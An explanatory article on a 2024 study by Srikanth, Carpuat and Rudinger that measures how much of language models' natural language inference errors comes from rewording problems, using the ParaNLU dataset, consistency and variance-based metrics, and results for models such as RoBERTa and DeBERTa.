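# Rachel Rudinger and Neha Srikanth on how often phrasing causes errors in natural language reasoning

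## What did the study ask, and how did it collect paraphrases?

Paraphrastic variability is the variation in a language model's answers that comes from the wording of a problem rather than its substance. Researchers usually test a model's reasoning by describing a short situation, asking a question about it and counting how often the model picks the right answer. Most such test sets contain only one wording of each problem. A correct answer is then evidence that the model can solve the problem in that wording, but a wrong answer could come from misinterpreting the words or from reasoning badly after interpreting them correctly.

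*How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) compares testing a model's reasoning to testing whether a child can add 7 and 7. If a teacher sets a word problem instead of the bare sum, the child has to understand the situation, recognise that it calls for 7 + 7, and then do the sum. The teacher can't tell from a wrong answer alone which step failed. Similarly, if a model solves 80 of 100 reasoning problems, we can't tell from the score how many of the 20 errors came from the language and how many from the reasoning. The study kept each problem the same, changed its wording, and estimated how likely a model is to be right on both phrasings or wrong on both.

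The three authors are computer scientists at the University of Maryland, and their paper appeared in September 2024 in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. Two of them, Srikanth and Rudinger, had worked on a related question in *Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't* (2022), where they edited the background of reasoning problems to see whether a model would take the change into account. Rudinger holds a CAREER grant, the US National Science Foundation's award for junior faculty, for work on the robustness, fairness and cultural adaptability of commonsense reasoning in language models. In *Rudinger Developing Large Language Models with Commonsense Reasoning* (2024), an article from UMIACS, one of the university's institutes, she says a major objective is to "advance the science of LLM evaluation in these areas".

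### The two reasoning tasks

Both tasks in the study are based on natural language inference (NLI), in which a model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Much everyday reasoning concerns the open cases. People performing on a stage are probably performing for an audience, but a reader who learns that they are at a rehearsal will drop that conclusion.

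Defeasible NLI tests this kind of revision. The model receives a premise, an uncertain hypothesis and a new sentence called the update. It must classify the update as a strengthener, which makes the hypothesis more likely, or a weakener, which makes it less likely. In one example, the premise is that a woman throws a bowling ball down an alley, and the hypothesis is that she is getting a strike. The update, that the ball falls in the gutter first, is a weakener.

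Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) introduced the task in *Thinking Like a Skeptic* and built its dataset from three older collections. They took premise and hypothesis pairs from SNLI, a large set of such pairs, mostly choosing ones in which the premise leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. ATOMIC supplied everyday events involving an anonymous "PersonX", with their likely causes and effects. SOCIAL-CHEM-101 supplied statements of social norms, such as that it is good to respect your parents, which serve as hypotheses without a premise. Crowdworkers then wrote strengtheners and weakeners for all three.

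In abductive NLI, a model reads two observations and chooses the better of two explanations for them. For example, George decided to buy a TV, and later it turned out just as he'd hoped. The model has to choose whether, in between, the TV had a cracked screen or George took it home, unpacked it and placed it where he wanted it. For *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues made over 20,000 such pairs of observations from the beginnings and ends of five-sentence stories. Crowdworkers wrote plausible middles, and workers in a separate task changed up to five words of a plausible middle to make it implausible.

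Each task has two possible answers, so guessing is right about 50% of the time. Srikanth and her co-authors divided every problem into a context, which they kept unchanged, and a target, which they had people reword. The target is the update in defeasible NLI and the pair of hypotheses in abductive NLI.

### Earlier tests with paraphrases

By 2024, researchers already knew that language models were sensitive to wording. For example, a model might complete "Homeland premiered on" with one network and "Homeland originally aired on" with another. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) found in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* that such contradictions were common. They assembled 328 phrasings of 38 factual relations. On average, BERT-large, one of the best-known language models of the time, gave matching answers to 61.1% of the pairs of phrasings.

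That test concerns recall of facts. In *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) tested inference, using 1,126 pairs of original and reworded problems in a form of NLI with only two labels. A paraphrasing model wrote the new versions and people checked them. The models changed their predictions on 8 to 16% of the pairs. RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, changed its answer on 5.5% of the paraphrases when it had been right on the original, and on 20.88% when it had been wrong. With two labels, changing a wrong answer makes it right, so about a fifth of RoBERTa's errors disappeared with the rewording.

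Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, automated the checking as well. The language model FLAN-T5 produced five rewordings of each hypothesis, and the researchers kept only those that the NLI model under test judged to entail the original and be entailed by it. Even so, at least one of the five changed the model's answer in 12.9% of cases on the kind of data it had trained on, and in 23.7% on other datasets. The rates for a single rewording would be lower, since these count a change caused by any of the five. They also cover only problems that the model first answered correctly, so they don't show how many wrong answers a rewording would have corrected.

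### What counts as a paraphrase

Any such test needs a rule for when two wordings pose the same problem. Strict equivalence of meaning is the obvious candidate, but it excludes much of the variation between writers. Srikanth and colleagues adopted a looser rule, which they call label-preserving paraphrase. A rewording of the target qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. The correct label stays the same.
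2. The new text does not contradict the context.
3. The new text remains consistent with the situation that the original evokes.

In their example of the difference, a man stands in front of a cashier at a grocery store. The hypothesis is that he is smiling, and the update, a strengthener, is "The man got a discount." "The man saved 10% with a coupon" counts as a paraphrase under the rule. The two sentences are not equivalent, since a man can get a discount of another size or without a coupon, but they give the same reason for smiling. A filter that requires entailment in both directions, like the one Arakelyan and colleagues used, should reject this pair. The Maryland team tried NLI models as automatic checkers and found them too strict.

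The rejected paraphrases show the limits of the rule. In one problem that Srikanth and colleagues print, two men carry skateboards down a sidewalk, the hypothesis is that they are walking to the skate park, and the update says they are adjusting their wheels as they walk. A paraphrase in which they change the settings on their wheels was admissible, but one in which they re-wax their boards was not. Waxing might still hint at a trip to the skate park, but it is a different activity and so a different situation. In another problem, a rejected paraphrase changed the label. Being too lazy to get out of bed weakens the claim that it is okay to cancel a job interview, and "You lack the motivation to leave the comfort of your bed" weakens it just as well. One crowdworker instead wrote that you feel sick and cannot make yourself get up, which would strengthen the claim because it is a decent excuse.

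Making the label an explicit condition addresses a problem that Verma and colleagues encountered. Crowdworkers had judged the team's paraphrases to be similar in meaning to the originals, but the team still had to drop 52 examples, about 4%, because the small change in wording might have changed the right answer.

The looser rule makes errors harder to interpret. A reader has to know that coupons lower prices to understand the coupon sentence, so a model that gets it wrong may lack that knowledge rather than a grasp of the language. The study assumes that knowledge of language and knowledge of the world can be separated, but the researchers acknowledge that some of the human paraphrases call for reasoning that falls between the two. They are therefore measuring something somewhat broader than "phrasing" in the everyday sense. They reply that the original crowdworker could just as easily have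 written the coupon sentence, and the model's credit on the test would then have depended on it. That is a good argument if the aim is to learn how much a test score depends on the wording a crowdworker happened to choose, but a weaker one if the aim is to separate misunderstanding from bad reasoning.

### Building ParaNLU

The team built its dataset, ParaNLU, from 1,000 existing problems: 250 from abductive NLI and 250 from each of the three parts of defeasible NLI. They chose each group of 250 so that half the problems were easy and half were difficult, according to AFLite, an adversarial filtering algorithm that searches for problems a simple classifier can solve from surface patterns.

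A small RoBERTa model converted each problem into a vector of numbers for AFLite. For the defeasible problems, the algorithm then trained 64 simple linear classifiers on random samples of 5,000 problems and tested them on the rest. A problem's score was the share of classifiers that got it right. Each round moved up to 500 of the highest-scoring problems above a threshold of 0.75 into the easy set, and the process repeated until a round moved fewer than 500. (One sentence in the paper calls problems below the threshold easy, but this appears to be a slip, given the paper's description of the algorithm.) The public version of the abductive dataset contains only problems that survived such filtering, so the team asked the dataset's creators for the discarded problems and used those as the easy half.

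Within each half, the team selected problems by how confident a larger RoBERTa model was in the correct answer, taking them in turn from each tenth of the scale between 0 and 1. The sample therefore ranges from problems on which this model was confidently right to problems on which it was confidently wrong. This range helps show where wording matters, but it makes the sample far from typical. RoBERTa answered only 51 to 54% of the chosen problems correctly in their original wording, against 83 to 91% on the full test sets, so the paper also gives figures reweighted to correct for the sampling.

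Three crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then reworded each problem, and each wrote three versions. The instructions presented abductive problems as short stories whose middle sentences needed rewriting, and defeasible problems as scenarios with supporting or weakening evidence, without describing either as a reasoning task. Workers saw the whole context, and as they typed, the page showed how much their vocabulary overlapped with the original, to encourage them to use different words. For abductive problems, each worker reworded both hypotheses, and the team randomly paired the plausible and implausible versions written by the same worker.

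One author then read every paraphrase in the context of its problem and discarded those that broke the rule. This left 7,782 paraphrases out of a possible 9,000 (nine per problem). The paper calls the set of paraphrases for one problem a bucket.

| Source of the problems | Reworded text | Paraphrased problems | Mean per original problem | Human accuracy on the source dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
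| Abductive NLI | Both hypotheses | 2,098 | 8.4 | 91.4% |
| Defeasible NLI, from SNLI | Update | 1,980 | 7.9 | 83.6% |
| Defeasible NLI, from ATOMIC | Update | 1,869 | 7.5 | 78.2% |
| Defeasible NLI, from SOCIAL-CHEM-101 | Update | 1,835 | 7.3 | 87.6% |

ParaNLU keeps the contexts fixed, so it measures the effect of rewording only part of a problem. Rewording the whole problem would probably change models' answers more often. In experiments by Verma and colleagues, every model changed its answer more often when both the premise and the hypothesis were reworded than when only one was, by 3.55 to 6.01 percentage points.

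### Validation and the missing human baseline

To check the author's judgement, a second author and two outside annotators marked a sample of 100 paraphrases as valid or invalid. Agreement among the four was high for this kind of judgement, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. As Srikanth and colleagues point out, this measures agreement on whether a paraphrase is valid, not on the correct answer to the reworded problem. They report no test in which new readers solved the paraphrased problems without knowing the intended label.

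Such a test would have been useful, because people do not fully agree on the original problems either. When Rudinger and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate updates written by others, the raters correctly identified 87 to 90% of the strengtheners but only 69 to 85% of the weakeners. The lowest rate was for weakeners from ATOMIC, where human accuracy on the task was also lowest, at 78.2%. Bhagavatula and colleagues report a higher human accuracy of 91.4% for abductive NLI, but they calculated it from the majority vote of three workers, which tends to hide individual mistakes.

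These human scores come from single wordings. A person who gets 80% of the problems right might miss the same 20% in every phrasing, or might change answers from one phrasing to the next. The study doesn't report a human consistency score, so we can't tell which. Perfect consistency is a sensible ideal for problems with a clear answer. But where readers already disagree about whether an update strengthens or weakens a hypothesis, a shift of emphasis may reasonably change the answer, and a model that changes its answer may be doing what many people would do. Some of the inconsistency measured on ParaNLU could be of this kind, but we can't tell how much without a human baseline.

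## How can the share of errors due to phrasing be calculated?

Each bucket in ParaNLU holds about eight phrasings of one problem, so a model can get some right and others wrong. Srikanth and colleagues base all their calculations on the share the model gets right, which they call θ (theta). If a model is right on six of eight phrasings, θ is 0.75 for that bucket. The average of θ over all buckets, E[θ], is the model's overall accuracy, A.

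### Paraphrastic consistency

Paraphrastic consistency, P_C, is the probability that a model is right on both or wrong on both of two phrasings of the same problem. Within one bucket, a randomly chosen phrasing has probability θ of being one the model gets right. Two independent choices are therefore both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)². Averaging over the buckets gives:

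P_C = E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²]

For a single bucket with θ = 0.75, this is 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625. The remaining 0.375 is the probability that the model is right on one phrasing and wrong on the other. A right answer followed by a wrong one has probability θ(1 − θ), and a wrong answer followed by a right one has the same probability, so the formula simplifies:

P_C = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)]

Replacing one random phrasing with another is as likely to turn a wrong answer right as a right answer wrong, so the model's accuracy stays the same on average.

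The definition counts a model as consistent even when it gets every phrasing wrong. It also works best for tasks with two possible answers, because with four options a model could choose a different wrong answer for every phrasing and still count as perfectly consistent. The measure that Elazar and colleagues used for factual recall avoids this problem because it compares the answers themselves.

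Srikanth and colleagues considered basing the metric on a model's confidence in the correct label. They decided against it because low confidence can mean either that the model did not understand the problem or that it understood but could not work out the answer, and training for accuracy does not teach a model to report the two separately. This is true, but a wrong answer is ambiguous in the same way. Scoring by correctness also discards information, since it treats a fall in confidence from 99% to 51% as no change and a fall from 51% to 49% as a complete reversal. The better argument for correctness is practical. Correctness determines the credit a model receives on a test, and using it makes P_C applicable to any task with right-or-wrong scoring in which rewording should not change the answer.

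### Splitting the variance

A model's P_C is easier to interpret after splitting the variance of its results into two parts. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), so the variance over all the answers is A(1 − A), and the variance within one bucket is θ(1 − θ). By the law of total variance, the total equals the average variance within buckets plus the variance of the bucket averages:

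A(1 − A) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is A − E[θ²] and the second is E[θ²] − A², so they add up to A − A².

Srikanth and colleagues call the first term the variance attributable to paraphrasing (VAP). The second reflects differences between problems, such as how hard they are. If wording had no effect, every θ would be either 0 or 1, and VAP would be 0. Substituting VAP into the formula for consistency gives P_C = 1 − 2·VAP. Dividing VAP by the total variance gives the proportion of variance attributable to paraphrasing:

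PVAP = VAP / (A(1 − A))

These formulas limit how low P_C can go. Var(θ) cannot be negative, so VAP is at most A(1 − A), and P_C is at least 1 − 2A(1 − A). The minimum is 0.5 for a model with 50% accuracy, 0.68 at 80% and 0.905 at 95%. A P_C of 0.905 is therefore the lowest possible value at 95% accuracy, but at 80% accuracy it would mean a PVAP of only about 30%.

A high P_C doesn't prove that a model is good at the task either. A model that labels every update a strengthener never changes its answer, so its P_C is 1, but it gets only about half of a balanced test right. For both reasons, the researchers recommend reporting P_C alongside accuracy. They plot the two against each other, with curves marking the lower bound and several levels of PVAP.

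The correlation between a model's correctness on two phrasings of the same problem is 1 − PVAP. The covariance is E[θ²] − A², which equals Var(θ), and dividing it by the total variance gives the correlation. Statisticians call this the intraclass correlation, a measure of how closely members of the same group resemble each other.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, apply intraclass correlation to repeated attempts at the same question, without rewording it. In their example, two agents both have 73% accuracy, but one has an intraclass correlation of 0.66 and the other 0.30. By the formulas above, the first agent would get the same result on two attempts at a question about 87% of the time, and the second about 72%.

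### Three models with 80% accuracy

Srikanth and colleagues illustrate their metric with three hypothetical models that all have 80% accuracy but very different patterns of error. The cases below follow those patterns, using five problems and treating each bucket's θ as exact.

| θ in the five buckets | VAP | P_C | PVAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 100% |
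| 1, 1, 1, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.096 | 0.808 | 60% |

The model in the top row fails one problem however it is worded, so phrasing explains none of its errors. The model in the middle row fails a fifth of the phrasings of every problem. In this case, according to the paper, "all errors are likely due to paraphrastic variability".

In the bottom row, which is the realistic one, "the share of errors due to phrasing" can mean several things. PVAP is 60%, but that is a share of variance, and variance does not change if right and wrong answers are swapped. Reversing every result in the bottom row would give a model with bucket accuracies of 0, 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Its accuracy would be 20%, but its PVAP would still be 60%.

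A more direct approach is to take a wrong answer and calculate the chance that the model would get another phrasing of the same problem right. Call this the recovery rate. Srikanth and colleagues do not calculate it, and both the term and the comparison that follows are additions to their analysis. The probability of a wrong answer followed by a right one is VAP, and the probability of a wrong answer is 1 − A, so:

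Recovery rate = VAP / (1 − A)

In the bottom row of the table, the share is 0.096 / 0.2, or 48%. We can check this by imagining five phrasings of each problem. The model gets 5 of the 25 answers wrong, two on the fourth problem and three on the fifth. With a new phrasing, it would answer the fourth problem correctly 60% of the time and the fifth 40% of the time. We would therefore expect rephrasing to correct 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.4 of the 5 errors, which is also 48%.

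Yet all of this model's errors are on problems that it sometimes solves, so someone could also say that phrasing is involved in 100% of them. This figure depends heavily on how many phrasings the researchers try. If a model gets only 5% of a problem's possible phrasings right, five phrasings have a 23% chance of including one that it gets right, and 50 have a 92% chance. The any-of-five rates that Arakelyan and colleagues reported have the same weakness.

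The recovery rate and PVAP are closely related. Since VAP is PVAP × A(1 − A), dividing by 1 − A leaves:

Recovery rate = A × PVAP

After a model fails a problem, we could give it either a new phrasing of the same problem or a different problem chosen at random. It would get the random problem right with probability A and the new phrasing right with probability A × PVAP, so PVAP is the second probability divided by the first. When PVAP is 100%, as in the middle row of the table, failing one phrasing of a problem doesn't make the model any more likely to fail another. The recovery rate in that row is still only 80%, not 100%, because the model fails a fifth of all phrasings.

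Of these figures, the recovery rate is closest to what the question in the paper's title ordinarily means. Verma and colleagues reported a rate of this kind for RoBERTa, finding that 20.88% of its wrong answers changed after rewording. Anyone can also calculate the recovery rate from a published accuracy (A) and P_C, as (1 − P_C) / (2(1 − A)).

Making a model more consistent would not necessarily make it more accurate, even if its recovery rate is high. If the model in the bottom row answered every phrasing of a problem with its most common answer to that problem, it would always solve the fourth problem and never the fifth, so its P_C would rise to 1 while its accuracy stayed at 80%. The same change would raise the accuracy of the model in the middle row to 100%.

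### The mix of problems

All of these figures also depend on which problems a test contains. If the model in the bottom row is tested on five more problems that it always solves, its accuracy rises to 90%, its P_C rises to 0.904, and its PVAP falls to 53%, although its behaviour on the original five is unchanged. Its recovery rate stays at 48% because the new problems add no errors.

Now suppose that the model never solves the five added problems. P_C is again 0.904, but accuracy is 40%, PVAP is 20% and the recovery rate is 8%. Two models can therefore have the same consistency score even if rewording corrects nearly half of one model's errors and very few of the other's.

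Geneticists know this problem from studying heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences. The classic discussion is *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), a reprint of a 1974 article. *Diversity and its causes* recounts Lewontin's argument that the split between genes and environment depends on "the actual distribution of genotypes and environments" in the population sampled. The same genes can produce a different heritability in a different set of environments. Likewise, a model's PVAP may be different on another collection of problems and phrasings.

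ParaNLU's sample is deliberately atypical, so its creators weight both accuracy and the averages in the formula for P_C by how common each level of model confidence is in the full test set. The weighted figures are the relevant ones for errors on the original tests.

### A bias in small buckets

The formulas so far assume that we know each bucket's θ exactly. In practice, researchers estimate it from a few paraphrases, and the printed formula then makes models look more consistent than they are. Squaring a bucket's observed accuracy effectively pairs every paraphrase in the bucket with every other and with itself. A paraphrase always agrees with itself, so with n paraphrases, n of the n² pairs are guaranteed to match.

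Suppose a model gets three of five phrasings right. The printed formula gives θ(1 − θ) = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. But six of the 20 ordered pairs of different phrasings go from a right answer to a wrong one, which gives a better estimate of 6/20 = 0.30. The printed formula gives four fifths of that. In general, with n phrasings, it multiplies VAP by (n − 1)/n.

ParaNLU's buckets contain 7.8 paraphrases on average, so the formula understates VAP by about one eighth. Multiplying VAP by n/(n − 1), which is about 1.15 here, corrects this. For example, a P_C of 0.90 would become about 0.885. PVAP and the recovery rate would also rise by about 15% of their value, because hundreds of buckets give a fairly precise estimate of A.

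Collecting more problems does not reduce the error, because it goes in the same direction in every bucket. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes this point about repeated answers to the same question and recommends pairing only different answers. In one of Wang's tests, with five answers per question, the uncorrected estimates had relative errors of about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions. The bias would be proportionally much smaller on ParaNLU, because Wang was measuring a small difference between two models.

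Other fields have estimators that include this correction. For example, *Large-scale survey of prion protein genetic variability in scrapie disease-free goats* uses one to measure how strongly a gene variant clusters within farms. If we treat buckets as farms and correctly answered phrasings as animals carrying the variant, the same formula gives a corrected value of 1 − PVAP, even when buckets differ in size.

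Srikanth and colleagues give the uncorrected formula in both the preprint and the published paper, and in the published version they say they used it for all models. Neither version mentions a small-sample correction. The code they released might include one, but nothing in the text suggests that it does.

The way the team collected the paraphrases probably makes models look more consistent too. Each worker wrote three versions of a problem, so in a full bucket of nine, a quarter of the pairs of different paraphrases come from the same person and may share that person's habits. All the workers also started from the original sentence, and independent authors writing from scratch would probably have produced more varied wordings. The formula cannot correct for this because it uses only the paraphrases that were collected.

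### From variance to causes

The variance within a bucket has a causal meaning that heritability usually lacks. The phrasings in a bucket differ only in their target text, so if a model always gives the same answer to the same input, any change in its answer within the bucket must come from the change in text. A model that samples its answers at random may change them even when the text stays the same. It is much harder to tell which of the model's abilities failed. *Beyond formal equivalence*, a review of research in evolutionary theory, makes the general point that components we can separate mathematically need not correspond to separate causal processes.

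Srikanth and colleagues assume that linguistic knowledge and world knowledge are separable. If they are, a paraphrase that requires the same world knowledge tests only the model's grasp of language, so changes in the model's answers within a bucket of paraphrases reveal linguistic failures. They conclude that inconsistent language ability will confound attempts to measure reasoning.

The calculation can miss errors caused by language, because a model may misread every phrasing in the same way. ParaNLU makes this more likely because it never rewords the context. Suppose that in the bowling example a model took "strike" to mean a blow. It would carry that misreading into all the paraphrases of the update, and might get every one of them wrong. The bucket's θ would then be 0 and the bucket would add nothing to VAP, so the errors would seem to come from reasoning.

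The opposite mistake can happen when a paraphrase makes the reasoning harder, as the coupon sentence does. A model that gets only that version wrong increases VAP even if it parsed every sentence correctly.

A model can also seem sensitive to wording because it lacks the knowledge to determine whether an update strengthens a hypothesis. Small features of the wording may then decide its answer, and its θ for that problem will tend to be near 0.5, where θ(1 − θ) is largest. The wording does cause each change of answer, but clearer wording would not supply the missing knowledge. Even a program that tossed a coin for every phrasing, without reading any, would have an expected PVAP of 100%.

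VAP can therefore be lower or higher than the share of errors that come from misunderstanding language. It is too low if a model misreads all the paraphrases of a problem in the same way. Guessing can push it too high, as can paraphrases that are harder than others.

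## What did the experiments find?

Srikanth and her co-authors tested five kinds of model, all much weaker than today's. The simplest, a bag-of-words model, classifies a text by the words and short phrases it contains. The BiLSTM, an older type of neural network, reads each sentence in both directions. It starts with ready-made numerical representations of words but learns everything else from examples of the task. RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3 are pretrained on a large amount of general text, then fine-tuned on labelled examples of the task. The researchers gave the fifth model, GPT-3 Curie, instructions and 36 solved examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it.

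The paper calls the three parts of the defeasible dataset δ-SNLI, δ-ATOMIC and δ-SOCIAL, after the collections they came from.

### RoBERTa's errors

The table gives the results for RoBERTa-large on the human paraphrases. Srikanth and colleagues reported the accuracy and P_C figures, which they corrected for how they had sampled the problems. The last three columns were calculated from the first two with the formulas above and are not in the paper.

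| Problems | Accuracy | P_C | PVAP | Recovery rate | Chance that a right answer fails on rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive NLI | 81.5% | 86.3% | 45% | 37% | 8% |
| δ-SNLI | 84.6% | 90.1% | 38% | 32% | 6% |
| δ-ATOMIC | 77.9% | 87.1% | 37% | 29% | 8% |
| δ-SOCIAL | 87.8% | 91.9% | 38% | 33% | 5% |

After getting one phrasing of a problem wrong, RoBERTa had roughly a one in three chance of getting another phrasing right. Correcting for the bias in small buckets would raise the recovery rates to between about 34% and 42%, so most of the errors would still remain after a rewording.

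Right answers were much more stable than wrong ones. RoBERTa would get 846 out of 1,000 δ-SNLI problems right. If we reworded every problem, about 50 of the right answers would become wrong and about 50 of the wrong ones would become right. That is 6% of the right answers but 32% of the wrong ones. A P_C of 90% can therefore make phrasing seem unimportant even when it affects a substantial share of the errors.

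The correction for sampling also affects the recovery rate less than it affects PVAP. Without the correction, RoBERTa's PVAP is between 48% and 61%, well above the figures in the table, but its recovery rate is between 26% and 35%, only slightly below the table's figures. The correction mainly gives more weight to problems that RoBERTa confidently gets right, and these contribute few errors.

### Comparing the models

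The next table shows the results for all the models on δ-SNLI, again with PVAP and the recovery rate added. The team fine-tuned "Unified RoBERTa" on all three parts of the defeasible dataset together.

| Model | Corrected accuracy | Corrected P_C | PVAP | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 52.6% | 80.9% | 38% | 20% |
| BiLSTM | 60.4% | 74.2% | 54% | 33% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 51.3% | 88.0% | 24% | 12% |
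| RoBERTa | 84.6% | 90.1% | 38% | 32% |
| Unified RoBERTa | 81.5% | 88.6% | 38% | 31% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 80.5% | 84.1% | 51% | 41% |

GPT-3 Curie was almost as consistent as RoBERTa here, although its accuracy was barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Srikanth and colleagues describe its consistency as competitive with that of a model fine-tuned on thousands of examples. The comparison is not very informative, because a model that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent, and one that favors one label will be fairly consistent. On abductive NLI, the bag-of-words model and the BiLSTM both had a P_C of 100%, with accuracies of 52.4% and 51.6%, almost certainly because each gave the same answer every time.

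PVAP and the recovery rate help identify the source of a model's errors only if the model has learned to do the task. Both are lowest for GPT-3 Curie, but its errors persisted across phrasings because its answers had little to do with the problems, not because it understood the language and failed only at the reasoning. The bag-of-words model had the same PVAP as RoBERTa, about 38%, although its accuracy was 32 percentage points lower.

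The paper says that improving accuracy may come at the cost of consistency, or vice versa. This trade-off appears between a model that always gives one answer and one that has begun to distinguish between problems. On the three defeasible datasets, for example, the BiLSTM was more accurate than the bag-of-words model but less consistent. The stronger models show little sign of a trade-off. RoBERTa had the highest corrected accuracy and corrected P_C on δ-SNLI and δ-SOCIAL, and DeBERTa was ahead of RoBERTa on both measures on δ-ATOMIC.

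Comparisons with DeBERTa need more caution, because the team chose the problems based on RoBERTa's confidence. Srikanth and colleagues call RoBERTa their best-performing model, but DeBERTa beat it by 3 to 7 percentage points on all four original test sets. RoBERTa leads only in corrected accuracy on the paraphrases, where it is ahead on three of the four datasets. RoBERTa's corrected accuracy is within five points of its score on the full test set, while DeBERTa's is 6 to 16 points below its own. On abductive NLI, DeBERTa's corrected accuracy is 77.3%, compared with 90.6% on the full test set.

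This could mean that a correction based on confidence does not work well for a model that played no part in choosing the problems. But some of the shortfall is probably real. Even before any correction, DeBERTa's accuracy on the chosen abductive problems fell 12 points, from 85.6% in the original wording to 73.5% in the paraphrases. The same drop across the whole test set would put its accuracy at about 78.5%, close to the corrected figure. On δ-SOCIAL, however, the same calculation gives about 88%, well above the corrected figure of 78.6%, so the paraphrases do not seem to account for the whole gap.

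RoBERTa's accuracy on the selected problems rose slightly when people reworded them, but the way the team selected the problems could have masked a drop. RoBERTa got many of the problems wrong in their original wording, and rewording those could only raise its score or leave it unchanged. Such gains would offset losses on the other problems. The unified RoBERTa, which the team did not use to select problems, lost between 3 and 6 points on the paraphrases.

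For DeBERTa on the chosen abductive problems, replacing the original wording with a paraphrase created more errors than it removed. The original wordings may therefore be easier, on average, than the paraphrases. Errors created and removed balance when one paraphrase replaces another, but they need not when a paraphrase replaces the original.

### Human and machine paraphrases

Collecting and checking thousands of human paraphrases is expensive, so the researchers tested whether machine-written ones would give the same results. They paraphrased the same 1,000 problems with two systems. One was a paraphrasing model with settings for how closely to preserve the meaning and how much to change the words and syntax. The other was a larger GPT-3 model, text-davinci-002, prompted with ten examples from ParaNLU. An author again removed any paraphrase that broke the rules, leaving 7,295.

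RoBERTa was more consistent on the machine paraphrases than on the human ones for abductive NLI, δ-SNLI and δ-ATOMIC, but not for δ-SOCIAL. The human paraphrases differed more from the original wording, with an average distance of 34 to 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 24 to 31 for the machine paraphrases. They also changed the sentence structure more, and a model trained to measure similarity of meaning gave them lower scores.

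One likely reason is that the human writers saw the whole problem, while the paraphrasing systems saw only the sentence to reword. People could use the context to add plausible details, such as a mantelpiece in one accepted paraphrase. Language models also tend to produce common sequences of words. In an example from Srikanth and colleagues, a sentence describes a man spraying a car with soap, which a model is unlikely to reword as "servicemen sprinkling the automobile with soap".

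They suggest that δ-SOCIAL was an exception because its problems have no premise and so offer less context. The measurements of variety fit this explanation. In δ-SOCIAL, human paraphrases differed from machine ones in vocabulary and similarity of meaning by about as much as in the other datasets, so a greater change of words is apparently not enough to make RoBERTa less consistent. But the difference in syntax was smallest in δ-SOCIAL, which could also explain the exception, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also can't separate the effect of seeing the context from the effect of having a human writer, because the team did not test machine paraphrases written with the context in view.

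Even so, given this result, earlier estimates from machine paraphrases, such as those of Verma and colleagues, may be too low. Filtering by entailment in both directions may lower the estimates further. The machine paraphrases in the Maryland study were 3 to 4% more likely than the human ones to pass this filter, so it would remove somewhat more of the human variation.

### Could annotation artifacts explain the inconsistency?

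An annotation artifact is a pattern in the wording of a dataset's examples that gives away the answer without any reasoning. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues identified several in SNLI. Crowdworkers had built that dataset by reading a premise and writing one hypothesis that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false. They often made a hypothesis false by adding a negation. To write one that might be true, they often added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick". Hypotheses that had to be true commonly used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", possibly because the instructions included the example "There are animals outdoors".

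These habits were strong enough that a simple text classifier given only the hypothesis chose the right label for 67% of SNLI problems. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. Researchers call this kind of classifier a partial-input baseline because it is given only part of each problem.

Artifacts in the training data are a less interesting possible explanation for inconsistency. If RoBERTa had learned to associate certain words with weakeners, a paraphrase without those words might change its answer. The change would come from that shortcut rather than from difficulty understanding different wordings of the same idea.

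To test this, Srikanth and colleagues trained another RoBERTa-large model on the updates without the premises or hypotheses. If it classified a problem's original update correctly, they labeled the problem likely to contain artifacts, and otherwise unlikely. They then measured the consistency of the ordinary RoBERTa model, which sees the full input, in each group. They left out abductive NLI because its creators had already filtered the public dataset to remove artifacts.

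| Problems | Artifacts | Full-input P_C, uncorrected | Full-input P_C, corrected | Update-only accuracy on paraphrases, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ-SNLI | likely | 74.7% | 91.4% | 81.8% |
| δ-SNLI | unlikely | 75.1% | 84.0% | 20.7% |
| δ-ATOMIC | likely | 76.4% | 87.4% | 77.6% |
| δ-ATOMIC | unlikely | 75.9% | 86.5% | 21.3% |
| δ-SOCIAL | likely | 73.9% | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| δ-SOCIAL | unlikely | 74.7% | 93.5% | 28.8% |

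If artifacts caused most of the inconsistency, P_C should be clearly lower where artifacts are likely. The uncorrected figures differ by less than one percentage point in every dataset. After correction, P_C in δ-SOCIAL is slightly lower where artifacts are likely, but in δ-SNLI it is lower where they are unlikely, and the difference is larger. RoBERTa was also less accurate on those δ-SNLI problems, which can reduce P_C by itself. But PVAP, which takes accuracy into account, was higher on them, at about 49% compared with 35% where artifacts are likely. This is good evidence that artifacts of the kind an update-only model can detect are not the main cause of the inconsistency.

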